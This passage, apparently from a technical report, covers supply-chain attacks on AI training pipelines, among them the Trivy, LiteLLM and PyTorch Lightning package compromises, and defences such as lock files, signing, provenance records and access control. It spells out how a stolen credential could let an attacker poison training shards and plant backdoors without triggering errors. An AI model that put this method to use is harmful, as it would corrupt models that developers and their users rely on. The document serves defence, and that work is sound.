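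That evening, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with a ready-made build step that many projects use to run Trivy. Projects usually choose a version of this step by its tag, a label that the step's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so projects using those tags ran it even if they hadn't changed which version they used. The code stole the projects' secrets and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. Projects that identified the step by its full commit hash, which changes whenever the code does, were safe. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, and Aqua advises users not to rely on it.

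LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs one way to call more than a hundred language models, ran Trivy in its build system. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM during a security scan. They blame three weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, the passwords were permanently available in it, and the build did not pin Trivy to a specific version.

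BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* raises some doubt about this account. It reports that a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March showed only a clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use the tampered build step either. The passwords may therefore have leaked from another machine that ran Trivy, such as a developer's laptop. In that case, pinning the Trivy version in the build system would not have helped. Replacing the permanent passwords with short-lived ones would have helped wherever the leak occurred, so it is the best candidate for stopping this step of the attack.

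On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to the registry. The later version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own.

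Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The download count makes it possible to check both figures:

119,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 3,000 downloads a minute

119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute

PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. The 40-minute figure would require nearly twice that traffic, all of it for the new versions, so PyPI's figure is much more plausible. PyPI's figure also implies that 40–50% of installations took the newest version.

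Specifying an exact version would have protected these users. LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, fixed the versions of its dependencies, and LiteLLM reports that the image's users were unaffected. A build that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had about an 11% chance (152 of 1,440 minutes) of getting a malicious one, and a build that did so every hour was certain to get one.

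The chain then reached Mercor, a supplier of training data to AI developers, which confirmed a breach. If the malicious package arrived through a routine installation, pinning the LiteLLM version would have kept it out, and credentials with narrow rights would have limited what a thief could reach. Mercor's customers could apply neither control and could only negotiate contract terms beforehand, such as prompt notice of a break-in, and check the data when it arrived.

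The scale of the LiteLLM attack took months to emerge. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company CloudSEK put it at more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) is more cautious and describes the credentials as possibly exposed. A company that records which package versions each of its machines installs can check its own exposure on the first day.

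### What importing PyTorch Lightning did

PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles the repetitive parts of a training program, so a malicious version runs inside the training job. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, `lightning`. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the package is normally downloaded about 311,000 times a day.

When a program imported either version, a hidden background process downloaded Bun, a legitimate tool for running JavaScript, and used it to run a credential stealer. Lightning itself kept working. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* notes that isolating the installation step gave no protection, because the malware ran only when a program imported the library. By then, a training job has usually loaded its secrets.

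According to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026), the malware searched more than 80 file locations for access tokens and copied every environment variable. It also looked for keys to the three largest cloud services and used them to read the customer's secret stores. OWASP recommends a dedicated secret manager, but this cannot protect a secret from malware on a machine that has permission to read that secret.

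The malware also tried to spread. With a stolen GitHub token, it could add files to as many as 50 branches (parallel versions of the code) in each repository. These files ran the malware again when somebody opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. The malware made the changes under the name "claude", so a reviewer might have mistaken them for routine work by Anthropic's coding agent.

The attackers probably had a long-lived publishing token. Snyk concludes that they uploaded the files directly, because neither version came from a successful run of Lightning's build system. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, agrees, and notes that the malicious files were produced with a newer version of Python than the genuine January release. Users were expecting version 2.6.2 because the project had tried and failed to release it in March, which made the malicious version less suspicious.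 Requiring a single-release token and a person's approval for each release would probably have stopped the upload. The maintainers have not confirmed how the attackers got in. Their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation on 12 May.

In their advisory, the maintainers do not say how long the two versions were available, and Costa reports only that PyPI quarantined them within hours. Automated scanners flagged the malware about 18 minutes after its release, according to Snyk, but people could still install it at that point. Meanwhile, an automation account that the attackers had probably taken over kept closing users' warnings on the project's GitHub page.

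The malware ran at every import until somebody removed it, so the exact length hardly matters to a company that installed either version. The company should search for both `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`, because OSV lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, an older name that people can still install, while Snyk and Costa found the malware only in `lightning`.

### Why a valid attestation is not enough

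In March and April, the attackers uploaded malicious packages without using the projects' normal build systems. PyPI recommends attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was produced, partly because they help users notice a release that did not come from the usual build process. This works only if the project normally publishes attestations. Lightning's genuine releases had none, so users could not distinguish the malicious releases by their missing attestations.

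After March, LiteLLM followed most of the standard advice. It isolated its build steps, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. But LiteLLM has acknowledged that its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to push and to approve the malicious packages. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the theft to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

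This version was at least as dangerous as the March versions. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that it ran every time Python started and gave the attackers a way back into the machine. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) add that it could load further code remotely, so the attackers could do more than steal passwords.

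Checking the signature on 1.107.0 would have given a user no reason for suspicion, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had made it. The Miasma worm of June 2026 reportedly also abused legitimate build identities and provenance attestations. That is plausible, but the October attack is firmer evidence because the pipeline's owner has confirmed it.

An attestation shows where a package was built, but not that it is harmless. It protects well against a thief with a publishing password, but poorly against someone who can start a normal release. To stop that attacker, the project needs an approval step that a stolen token cannot complete, such as a colleague touching a physical security key. This works only if the colleague reads the change before approving it.

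### How a stolen credential could become poisoned data

Suppose that an engineer at the example company imports a malicious package on a laptop that holds a cloud key, and the key permits changes to the store of cleaned code. The attack could then go as follows:

1. The malware sends the key to the attacker.
2. The attacker downloads one shard, which is one of the many files that make up a large dataset.
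3. The attacker adds poisoned documents and uploads the shard under its old name.
4. The next training run reads the shard as usual.

None of these steps would cause an error. The company has already filtered the data, so the poison does not have to pass the filter. An attacker with write access to the store needs to write only 250 poisoned documents. Getting that many into a corpus through blog comments would mean trying about 190,000 pages, at the inclusion rates Graf and colleagues measured.

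The change would be small. If a token is about four characters long, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would take up:

250 × 1,680 × 4 ≈ 1.7 million characters, or about 1.7 MB

That is 0.17% of a one-gigabyte shard. The attacker could also delete the same amount of ordinary text to keep the file the same size.

An attacker with a GitHub token could weaken a data filter or raise the sampling weight of one source. An attacker with a data supplier's password could change examples before delivery, and the customer's fingerprint check would not detect the change because the supplier would compute the fingerprints afterwards. Malware inside the training job could alter the loss calculation in memory without touching the stored data, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in their experiments.

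None of these incidents is known to have altered training data. Investigators found malware that stole credentials and spread itself, but reported no changes to datasets. This is only mildly reassuring, because they mostly examined the malicious packages rather than the victims' data, and a thief could use or sell a stolen key months later. Aqua, LiteLLM and the Lightning maintainers advise replacing credentials, finding infected files or versions, and checking logs. A company that trains models should also compare its stored data with fingerprints from before the incident. Without these, it may have to rebuild the affected files from their original sources.

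### Exact versions, hashes and waiting periods

In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package on PyPI (Fadilpašić, 2026). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes another credential stealer that ran at every Python start. Because these attacks have continued, controls that would also work against the next hijacked package are much more useful than blocking the versions named in this section.

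The easiest control to adopt is a lock file. It lists the exact version of every package a program needs, including the dependencies of those packages, with a hash (fingerprint) of each file.

```bash
# Unsafe: installs whichever version is newest
pip install litellm

# Safer: installs only files that match the listed hashes
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

PyPI warns that the command `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes. The build system's own tools need fixed versions too. A company that had locked every package in its product but referenced Trivy by tag would still have run the malicious code on 19 March.

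A lock file can also lock in a malicious package. Snyk found a public lock file that contained the hash of the malicious Lightning 2.6.3. Its owner had evidently updated it while that release was available, and from then on the hash check would have accepted only the malicious file for that version. Pinned versions also need to be updated over time. The safe-loading settings described earlier need PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, so a team that pinned its versions in 2025 and never updated them would still have the older flaws.

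A waiting period makes updates safer. The installer ignores any release that is less than, say, three days old, which gives other people time to find malware. In uv, a common Python installer, this takes two lines:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"  # three days
```

The table shows how long several malicious releases were available, based on figures from Aqua, PyPI and a Korean account of LiteLLM's October report, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Attackers also hijacked Telnyx, another Python package, in March.

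| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy's build step | About 12 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a container image | 2 hours 34 minutes |

Waiting three days before installing would have been more than enough to avoid all the compromised new releases. The delay might not have helped with Trivy's build step, because the attackers attached new code to old version numbers, a change visible only in the commit hash.

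One objection is that if everybody waits, nobody will be left to discover the malware. Automated scanners partly solve this problem, since they flagged Lightning within about 18 minutes without waiting for a victim. But the first report about LiteLLM in March took 1 hour and 19 minutes, and concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports, so scanners do not yet fully replace early users. A three-day wait would also fail to stop malware that looks harmless for its first week.

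Waiting to adopt new releases also delays security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. This exception is sensible if someone checks that the update fixes a known flaw.

### An internal package mirror

An internal mirror is a company's own server of approved packages. Training machines install from it and need no access to PyPI, so the company can enforce hash checks and waiting periods in one place instead of relying on every engineer to set them up.

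Aqua's commercial products contain a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and gets a security review before each update. The malicious version 0.69.4 never reached that copy.

A package mirror's protection comes from delaying and reviewing new releases. A mirror that copies every release automatically can make matters worse, because it will also copy malicious ones and may keep supplying them after PyPI has removed the originals. Somebody therefore has to block bad versions on the mirror as soon as a warning appears. Researchers who want to try a new library immediately will find the approval process annoying, and may install packages on their laptops instead. A separate experimental area, with no production data or credentials, gives them somewhere to try new libraries.

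### Credentials and build machines

An attacker who steals a long-lived publishing token can use it for months. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, gives a project's build system a token that expires soon after it is issued. Projects that use it don't need to store long-lived tokens like those that attackers stole from LiteLLM in March and probably from Lightning in April.

Malware can steal short-lived tokens while they are still valid. The malware in Trivy's build step read secrets from the memory of the running build process. An attacker who automates the next step needs only seconds to use a stolen token. The job that publishes a package should therefore run as little outside code as possible and run separately from the scans and tests, so that the scanner's machine has no publishing credentials for a malicious scanner to steal.

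A training job needs credentials to read data and save checkpoints. A run may last for weeks, so the system has to keep renewing short-lived credentials, and malware inside the job would get the renewed ones too. What the credentials permit therefore matters more here than how long they last. The example company lets its training job read the cleaned code but not change it, so malware in the job could steal the code but couldn't poison the store.

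Two of the attacks also depended on credentials that their owners had failed to revoke: the ones Aqua missed on 1 March and LiteLLM's master key. A list of all credentials, showing who owns each one and which systems it opens, makes it much more likely that all of them will be replaced. Short lifetimes limit the damage from any credentials the list omits.

### Restricting outbound traffic

Malware that steals credentials has to send them to the attacker. In March, the malware in Trivy and LiteLLM sent them to domains that resembled the companies' real ones. A build machine that could contact only a short list of approved domains would have blocked both transfers.

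The list is less effective if it includes GitHub, as many such lists do. When its main route failed, the Trivy malware tried to upload the secrets to a new repository in the victim's GitHub account. Three of the Lightning malware's four channels used GitHub. A company can reduce this risk by copying the code it needs to an internal server and leaving GitHub off the list.

The example company cut its training machines off from the internet. The Lightning malware would have failed early there, because it had to download Bun before it could run the credential stealer. Network restrictions do not stop malware from changing local files, though, so they are a better defence against theft than against poisoning.

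### Package names that AI coding tools invent

AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If a tool repeatedly invents the same plausible name, an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI and wait for someone to install it, without stealing anything from an established project. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of its malware arrives as new packages, so a malicious one does not stand out.

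The other controls give uneven protection here. A lock file would just record the hash of the attacker's package. A waiting period would not help if the attacker had registered the name a month earlier. Checking that the package exists would not help either, because the attacker has already published it.

An internal mirror handles this problem well, since installation fails for any name that nobody has approved. The reviewer then checks the package's age, source repository and publisher, and whether an established project's documentation mentions it. Coding agents should not be allowed to approve new packages themselves. Otherwise, an agent that gets an error about a missing package may try similar names until one installs.

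## Access control, signatures and provenance records for data and checkpoints

An attacker with a stolen cloud key could replace a file of cleaned training data without causing any error. To detect the change, the company needs a record of the file's original contents, kept where the attacker cannot edit it. Engineers build such records with cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one letter in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

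A hash by itself mostly protects against accidental changes. If the list of hashes is in the same folder as the data, an attacker who can replace a file can also update its hash to match. Signing the list with a private key makes this much harder, because the attacker would have to steal the key as well. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list has not changed since it was signed. The company should keep the private key in a separate signing service.

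### One shard from arrival to checkpoint

Suppose shard 417 is a one-gigabyte file of repository code in the example company's training data. As soon as the scraper finishes writing the file, it hashes it, which takes a modern processor a second or two. The provenance record starts with this hash, so it contains no evidence of anything that happened to the code earlier.

The hash goes into a manifest, a list of files and their hashes. The entry for shard 417 also gives the code's source repositories and their versions, the download date and the scraper version. The signing service signs each day's manifest. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, also recommends signing a dataset when it arrives.

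The shard then goes into storage that nobody can overwrite. Many cloud services offer a retention lock, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. A corrected shard becomes a new file with its own entry, and the old one remains. The NSA recommends the same for its append-only database, but accepts that a company may need to delete old material. Privacy law can also require deletion. In that case, the company should at least record what it removed and why.

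Next, the filter reads the raw shard and writes a cleaned one. The log records the hash of the input, the exact version of the filter, its settings and the hash of the output. If the filter always gives the same output for the same input, a second machine can repeat the step and compare hashes. Suppose that someone has tampered with ten cleaned shards. Repeating a random 5% of all the filtering would expose at least one of them with a probability of:

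1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Repeating all of the processing would expose every altered output, but it would double the computation. This check works poorly when a language model rewrites the text, because the wording may differ each time. In that case, the company can only record the model, the prompt and the hash of the result.

The training job checks the manifest's signature before training starts and hashes each shard while reading it. Checking the shards the night before is weaker because an attacker would have several hours to swap one. If the database fails the check, the NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the whole database.

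Finally, the training platform writes a signed record for each checkpoint. A shortened one might look like this:

```yaml
checkpoint: assistant-step-4000
weights: sha256:9f1c...
started_from: sha256:41d0...   # base model
data: sha256:b7e2...           # root of the hash tree
data_order: seed 1187, examples 1 to 512000
code: commit 6c0a...
container: sha256:e83d...      # installed software
settings: sha256:0a97...
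approved_by: [data engineering lead, machine-learning lead]
```

The company needs the data order to know which data the model had trained on by step 4,000, rather than just which data the run could have used. A changed library could go unnoticed without the container's hash, even if the company's own code was intact.

### How a hash tree exposes one changed file

The `data` line in this record is a single hash that covers the whole dataset. It comes from a hash tree, or Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains.

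A toy hash makes this possible to follow by hand. Suppose four files, A to D, have the fingerprints 17, 42, 63 and 88. To combine a pair, multiply the left number by 3 and the right by 7, add them, and keep the last two digits. A and B give 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, so 45. C and D give 805, so 05. Combining 45 and 05 gives 170, so the root is 70. Now someone edits file C, and its fingerprint becomes 64:

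```text
        Original                  After the edit

           70                           91
        /      \                     /      \
      45        05                 45        08
     /  \      /  \               /  \      /  \
   17    42  63    88           17    42  64    88
   A     B   C     D            A     B   C     D
```

The roots differ, so something has changed. The left branch still gives 45, which clears A and B. The right branch has changed from 05 to 08, and below it only C differs. (An attacker could easily find another file that gave 63 under this toy hash. With SHA-256 that is not feasible.)

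With four files, comparing two plain lists would be just as quick, but the tree is useful for a large corpus. For about a million shards it has 20 levels, so a program can find one changed shard with about 40 comparisons. A training machine can also check a single shard against the signed root with 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, instead of the full manifest. A program still has to read every byte to compute the current hashes.

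### Signing models

The same method works for a finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) describes it as suitable for any model format and size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool writes a manifest with the path and hash of every file in the model. The signature therefore also covers the tokenizer and chat template.

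A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account or build system and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no permanent key for an attacker to steal, and it can watch the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

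Whoever checks a model's signature has to specify whose it should be. If a company accepted any valid signature, an attacker could sign a tampered model under their own name and pass the check. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a verification command that takes both the claimed identity and the service that vouches for it.

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher using this system. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard. A company that downloads a base model from elsewhere may well find no signature, and would then have to compare the files with hashes on the publisher's site.

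Google (2025) explains that a signature lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. The signature does not prove anything about how they created it. OpenSSF (2025) announced a fuller specification in June of that year and planned to add information about training data sources and hardware to the signature format.

### SLSA levels and in-toto attestations

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing how well a developer protects a build, the process that turns source code into a finished package. Its *Build* page defines four levels, starting at Level 0, which has no requirements.

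| Level | What the developer must provide | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A record signed by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a hardened platform | Tampering during the build |

A training run can be treated as a build, with the checkpoint as the package. At level 2, the training platform signs the checkpoint's record, so an engineer cannot forge one on a laptop. At level 3, the platform must also keep the signing key out of reach of the training job, because a malicious dependency running in the job could steal it.

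SLSA version 1.2 also restored a track for source code, which SLSA describes as providing increasing levels of trust in how each revision was created. This fills a gap, since protecting the build does not stop a sabotaged loss function from producing a sabotaged model.

In-toto is a common format for the signed statements. Each statement names one or more files by hash and contains a typed claim about them. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all take this form. The example company's release service could therefore apply one rule to all of them. It would refuse any checkpoint without three statements about the same weights, showing that the company's platform trained the model, that the model passed the test suite and that two people approved it.

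### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a customer can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. A version for AI adds models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about fifty "minimum elements" for it in May. For a dataset, these include its hash, origin, collection method, processing and any larger dataset it came from. For a model, they include the hash of its weights and the models it derives from. The software still needs an ordinary bill of materials, and CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, updated the minimum elements for that in July.

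Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7 list cannot serve as a baseline because it is voluntary, and that some items, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter starting list. They also note that many of the largest developers treat training data and its history as trade secrets, so customers will often find those fields empty for the most widely used models. They recommend keeping these fields and marking them as unknown. This is better than omitting them, because buyers can see what the supplier has withheld, but it does not help trace poison in the undisclosed data.

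The two main file formats for component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, and several security companies sell tools that produce these lists. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally, but they consider practical use to be at an early stage. They suggest that buyers begin by requiring suppliers to track their components and answer questions about them, even without sharing the list. Buyers would then have to trust that suppliers answer truthfully. The requirement would add little work for the example company, which needs the same information to recover from poisoning.

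### Poison that was there before the signature

The table summarises what each record can prove and what it leaves open.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or hash tree | The file matches an earlier fingerprint | Whether the fingerprint is genuine | Routine for software packages; patchy for datasets |
| Signed manifest or model | The files have not changed since a named party signed them | Whether they were safe at the time | NVIDIA's own models; Kaggle is adopting it |
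| SLSA record | Which platform built the file, and from what | Whether the source and data were safe | Mostly software projects |
| In-toto statement | Who made a given claim about a given file | Whether the claim is true | PyPI's attestations, among others |
| AI bill of materials | What the supplier declares is inside | Anything the supplier omits or doesn't know | Early adopters |

Access controls, signatures and provenance records cannot show that data was clean to begin with. If a repository owner plants 250 poisoned files and the scraper collects them, the company will hash, sign and safely store them, and they will pass verification before training because they haven't changed since. In the same way, LiteLLM's real pipeline signed a malicious release in October 2026, and the Miasma worm reportedly abused genuine provenance too.

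Signing early still narrows the search for where a document was poisoned. If the document matches its hash from the day it arrived, the company can rule out a later break-in and investigate the source. If it doesn't match, someone changed it while the company held it. A vendor that signs each writer's work on submission would start the record even earlier and prevent anyone at the vendor from editing examples without detection before delivery.

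### Insiders and the ByteDance case

Employees are harder to stop than thieves because they have legitimate credentials and may be able to sign what they have altered. In the best-known case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. Fortune (2024) described social media posts alleging that an intern had caused up to $10 million in damage to the company's AI training. ByteDance called such rumours seriously exaggerated.

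ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources (TechNode, 2024). The company said this disrupted a research project but did not affect official projects or other business operations.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026. Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). But Tian has said that the 500,000 yuan consists of his wages and some of the company's legal costs.

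There is a much larger dispute about what Tian did. In an interview published on 12 October 2026, he admitted using a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times over some ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources, and he denied wider sabotage. Former colleagues responded with a document alleging about four months of interference with two projects. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (君泽, 2026) summarises their claims, which include noise added to a text encoder's weights and changes that made training faults impossible to reproduce. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new details by 13 October.

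The two versions call for different controls. On Tian's account, the weakness was that one intern could stop another's jobs, which ordinary permissions should prevent. If the colleagues are right, the team also needed to verify its files. A hash check before each run would have exposed the altered encoder. The colleagues say that on 30 July someone happened to notice modified PyTorch code in one machine's container, and that login records then pointed to Tian. Comparing the container with an approved hash could have revealed such a change at the start of the next run and spared the team months of looking for faults in hardware and data.

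Both versions describe disruption of training, and nobody has alleged a hidden backdoor in a released model. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider can interfere with a training pipeline, but it is little help in estimating how likely insiders are to plant backdoors.

In a separate case, a Beijing court has since sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, plus about 204,000 yuan in compensation, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). An automatically generated brief from DoNews (2026) says he logged in to a disused cluster and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data. If the brief is right about the cluster, removing access to it would have prevented the loss, whether or not the deletion was deliberate.

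### Separate roles, two approvals and logs

The example company divides its permissions so that no single account can alter data, train on it and release the result. A dash means no access.

| Account | Raw code | Cleaned code | Training code | Checkpoints | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper | Add | – | – | – | – |
| Filter job | Read | Add | – | – | – |
| Data engineer | Read | Read, propose changes | – | – | – |
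| Machine-learning engineer | – | Read | Read, propose changes | Read | – |
| Training job | – | Read | Read | Add | – |
| Release manager | – | – | – | Read | Request |

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Add-only access is narrower than full write access because it doesn't permit overwriting. Access also has to end when the project or job does, which companies easily forget.

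A second person approves each proposed change to the data or training code, and each release. The system should attach the approval to the hash of the exact files, so nobody can obtain approval for one version and substitute another. The approver should also confirm with a physical security key, which a thief with stolen tokens would not have.

Two-person approval can become a formality if approvers receive dozens of requests a day, and a company with three engineers cannot fully separate the roles. Approval matters most for changes to the data mix, filters, loss function and released model.

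Logs help catch harmful changes that the permissions allow. To make a log tamper-evident, the system puts the hash of each entry into the next one. Editing an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the following entry. An administrator who controls the log could recalculate every later hash, so the company sends the latest hash to an outside service every hour. The administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving evidence. Somebody also has to read the log, or at least set up alerts for unusual changes.

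### Finding every affected checkpoint

Suppose that the company learns that one of its vendor's writers planted 250 poisoned examples. It stops any pending release, suspends the writer's access and keeps copies of the evidence. It then follows the records forward:

1. The vendor's records link the writer to particular examples, and the manifests link those examples to shards.
2. The transformation logs show which cleaned shards contain them.
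3. The checkpoint records show which runs used those shards, and when each run first reached one of the poisoned examples.
4. The `started_from` lines lead to models that the company later fine-tuned from an affected checkpoint.
5. Records of synthetic data show whether an affected model wrote examples for any other model.

If the company cannot tell which examples are poisoned, it should treat all of the writer's work as suspect. Affected versions of the model may also exist outside the company, since customers may have fine-tuned it. A bill of materials with the hash of the weights would let customers check whether they have an affected version.

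Rolling back means returning to a checkpoint from before the poison. This often saves less work than it seems to. Suppose that the fine-tuning run used 512,000 examples in random order, in 4,000 steps of 128. With 250 poisoned examples spread through the run, the first one would appear, on average, at about:

512,001 ÷ 251 ≈ example 2,040, or step 16

Almost every checkpoint from the run is therefore affected, and the company has to start again from the base model. Rollback works better if the poison entered later. If it was only in user feedback, for example, the company could return to the last checkpoint before preference training and keep all the fine-tuning.

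The company also needs to keep the checkpoints it may want to return to. Resuming a run partway through requires the optimiser's internal values as well as the weights. Together these take up about 14 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, or roughly 98 GB per checkpoint for a model with 7 billion parameters. A sensible compromise is to keep full checkpoints at the end of each stage and a few within it, with a copy that the training staff cannot delete.

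### Deciding whether to retrain

In the meantime, the company can restore the previous release if its records show that release was never trained on the writer's examples. The decision about the affected model depends on what the poison does and how much retraining would cost.

Training on examples that contradict the payload is quicker than retraining, but the company would have to know the payload, and the writer might have planted another. It is acceptable as a temporary repair for a minor problem, like a slanted opinion of one product. If a backdoor makes the model write vulnerabilities into customers' code, the company should retrain without the writer's examples, especially since fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining.

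The choice is much harder for a developer that discovers poison in a pretraining corpus, because retraining could involve trillions of tokens. If the poisoned documents pushed a harmless opinion, few developers would retrain. If they targeted an agent that runs commands, the developer might restrict the model to uses where the payload can do little damage, and exclude the documents from the next model's training data. In that case it should also tell customers, who may face risks that the developer cannot judge.

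### What the NSA and its partners advise

*AI Data Security*, the guidance cited above, came out in May 2025 as version 1.0. The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. It has ten general practices:

- Use reliable sources and track where data came from.
- Verify integrity with hashes during storage and transfer.
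- Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision.
- Process data on trusted, isolated infrastructure.
- Classify data and control access to it.
- Encrypt it.
- Store it on certified devices.
- Use privacy-preserving techniques where practical.
- Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
- Keep reassessing the risks.

Signed revisions are particularly useful against insiders because they tie each change to a person. Encryption offers limited protection against poisoning. It keeps outsiders from reading the data, but an employee whose job includes editing the data can still edit it.

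Some of the NSA's advice on poisoning looks weaker now. If there are only a few poisoned examples, the agency recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" them. The 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues, published later in 2025, suggest that this is a poor defence against backdoors. The NSA also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually come from natural drift and abrupt ones from attackers. But slow-drip poisoning can cause gradual changes too, and a backdoor may not change ordinary performance at all.

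Under the guidance, model providers should also certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A provider could honestly certify this after little checking, so a buyer should ask what checks it ran. The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid using it until some trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of general-purpose models could follow that advice, but it is realistic for a company fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose, which may get enough data from suppliers it knows.

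## Screening data and testing models for poison

A company that hashes and signs every file can still train on poison, because a file may already be poisoned when the company first signs it. To find the poison, the company has to examine the data's contents or the finished model's behaviour. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* groups defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some limit their effect during training, and others test the model afterwards, usually with access to its weights and a small set of clean data. The table divides these groups further.

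| Defence | What the defender needs | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filters and deduplication | The text alone | Removes badly formed and repeated documents | Well-written poison in many different wordings |
| Anomaly detection | A dataset that is mostly clean | Removes unusual examples | Poison that resembles the rest of the data |
| Tracing behaviour to training examples | A known bad output and the training data | Finds the examples that probably caused it | Backdoors that nobody has noticed yet |
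| Robust training with guarantees | Control of the training run | Proves that a limited amount of poison cannot change an answer | Large generative models |
| Model scanning | The model's files | Searches for a hidden trigger | Triggers the model has not memorised, and payloads that vary |

### Quality filters and deduplication

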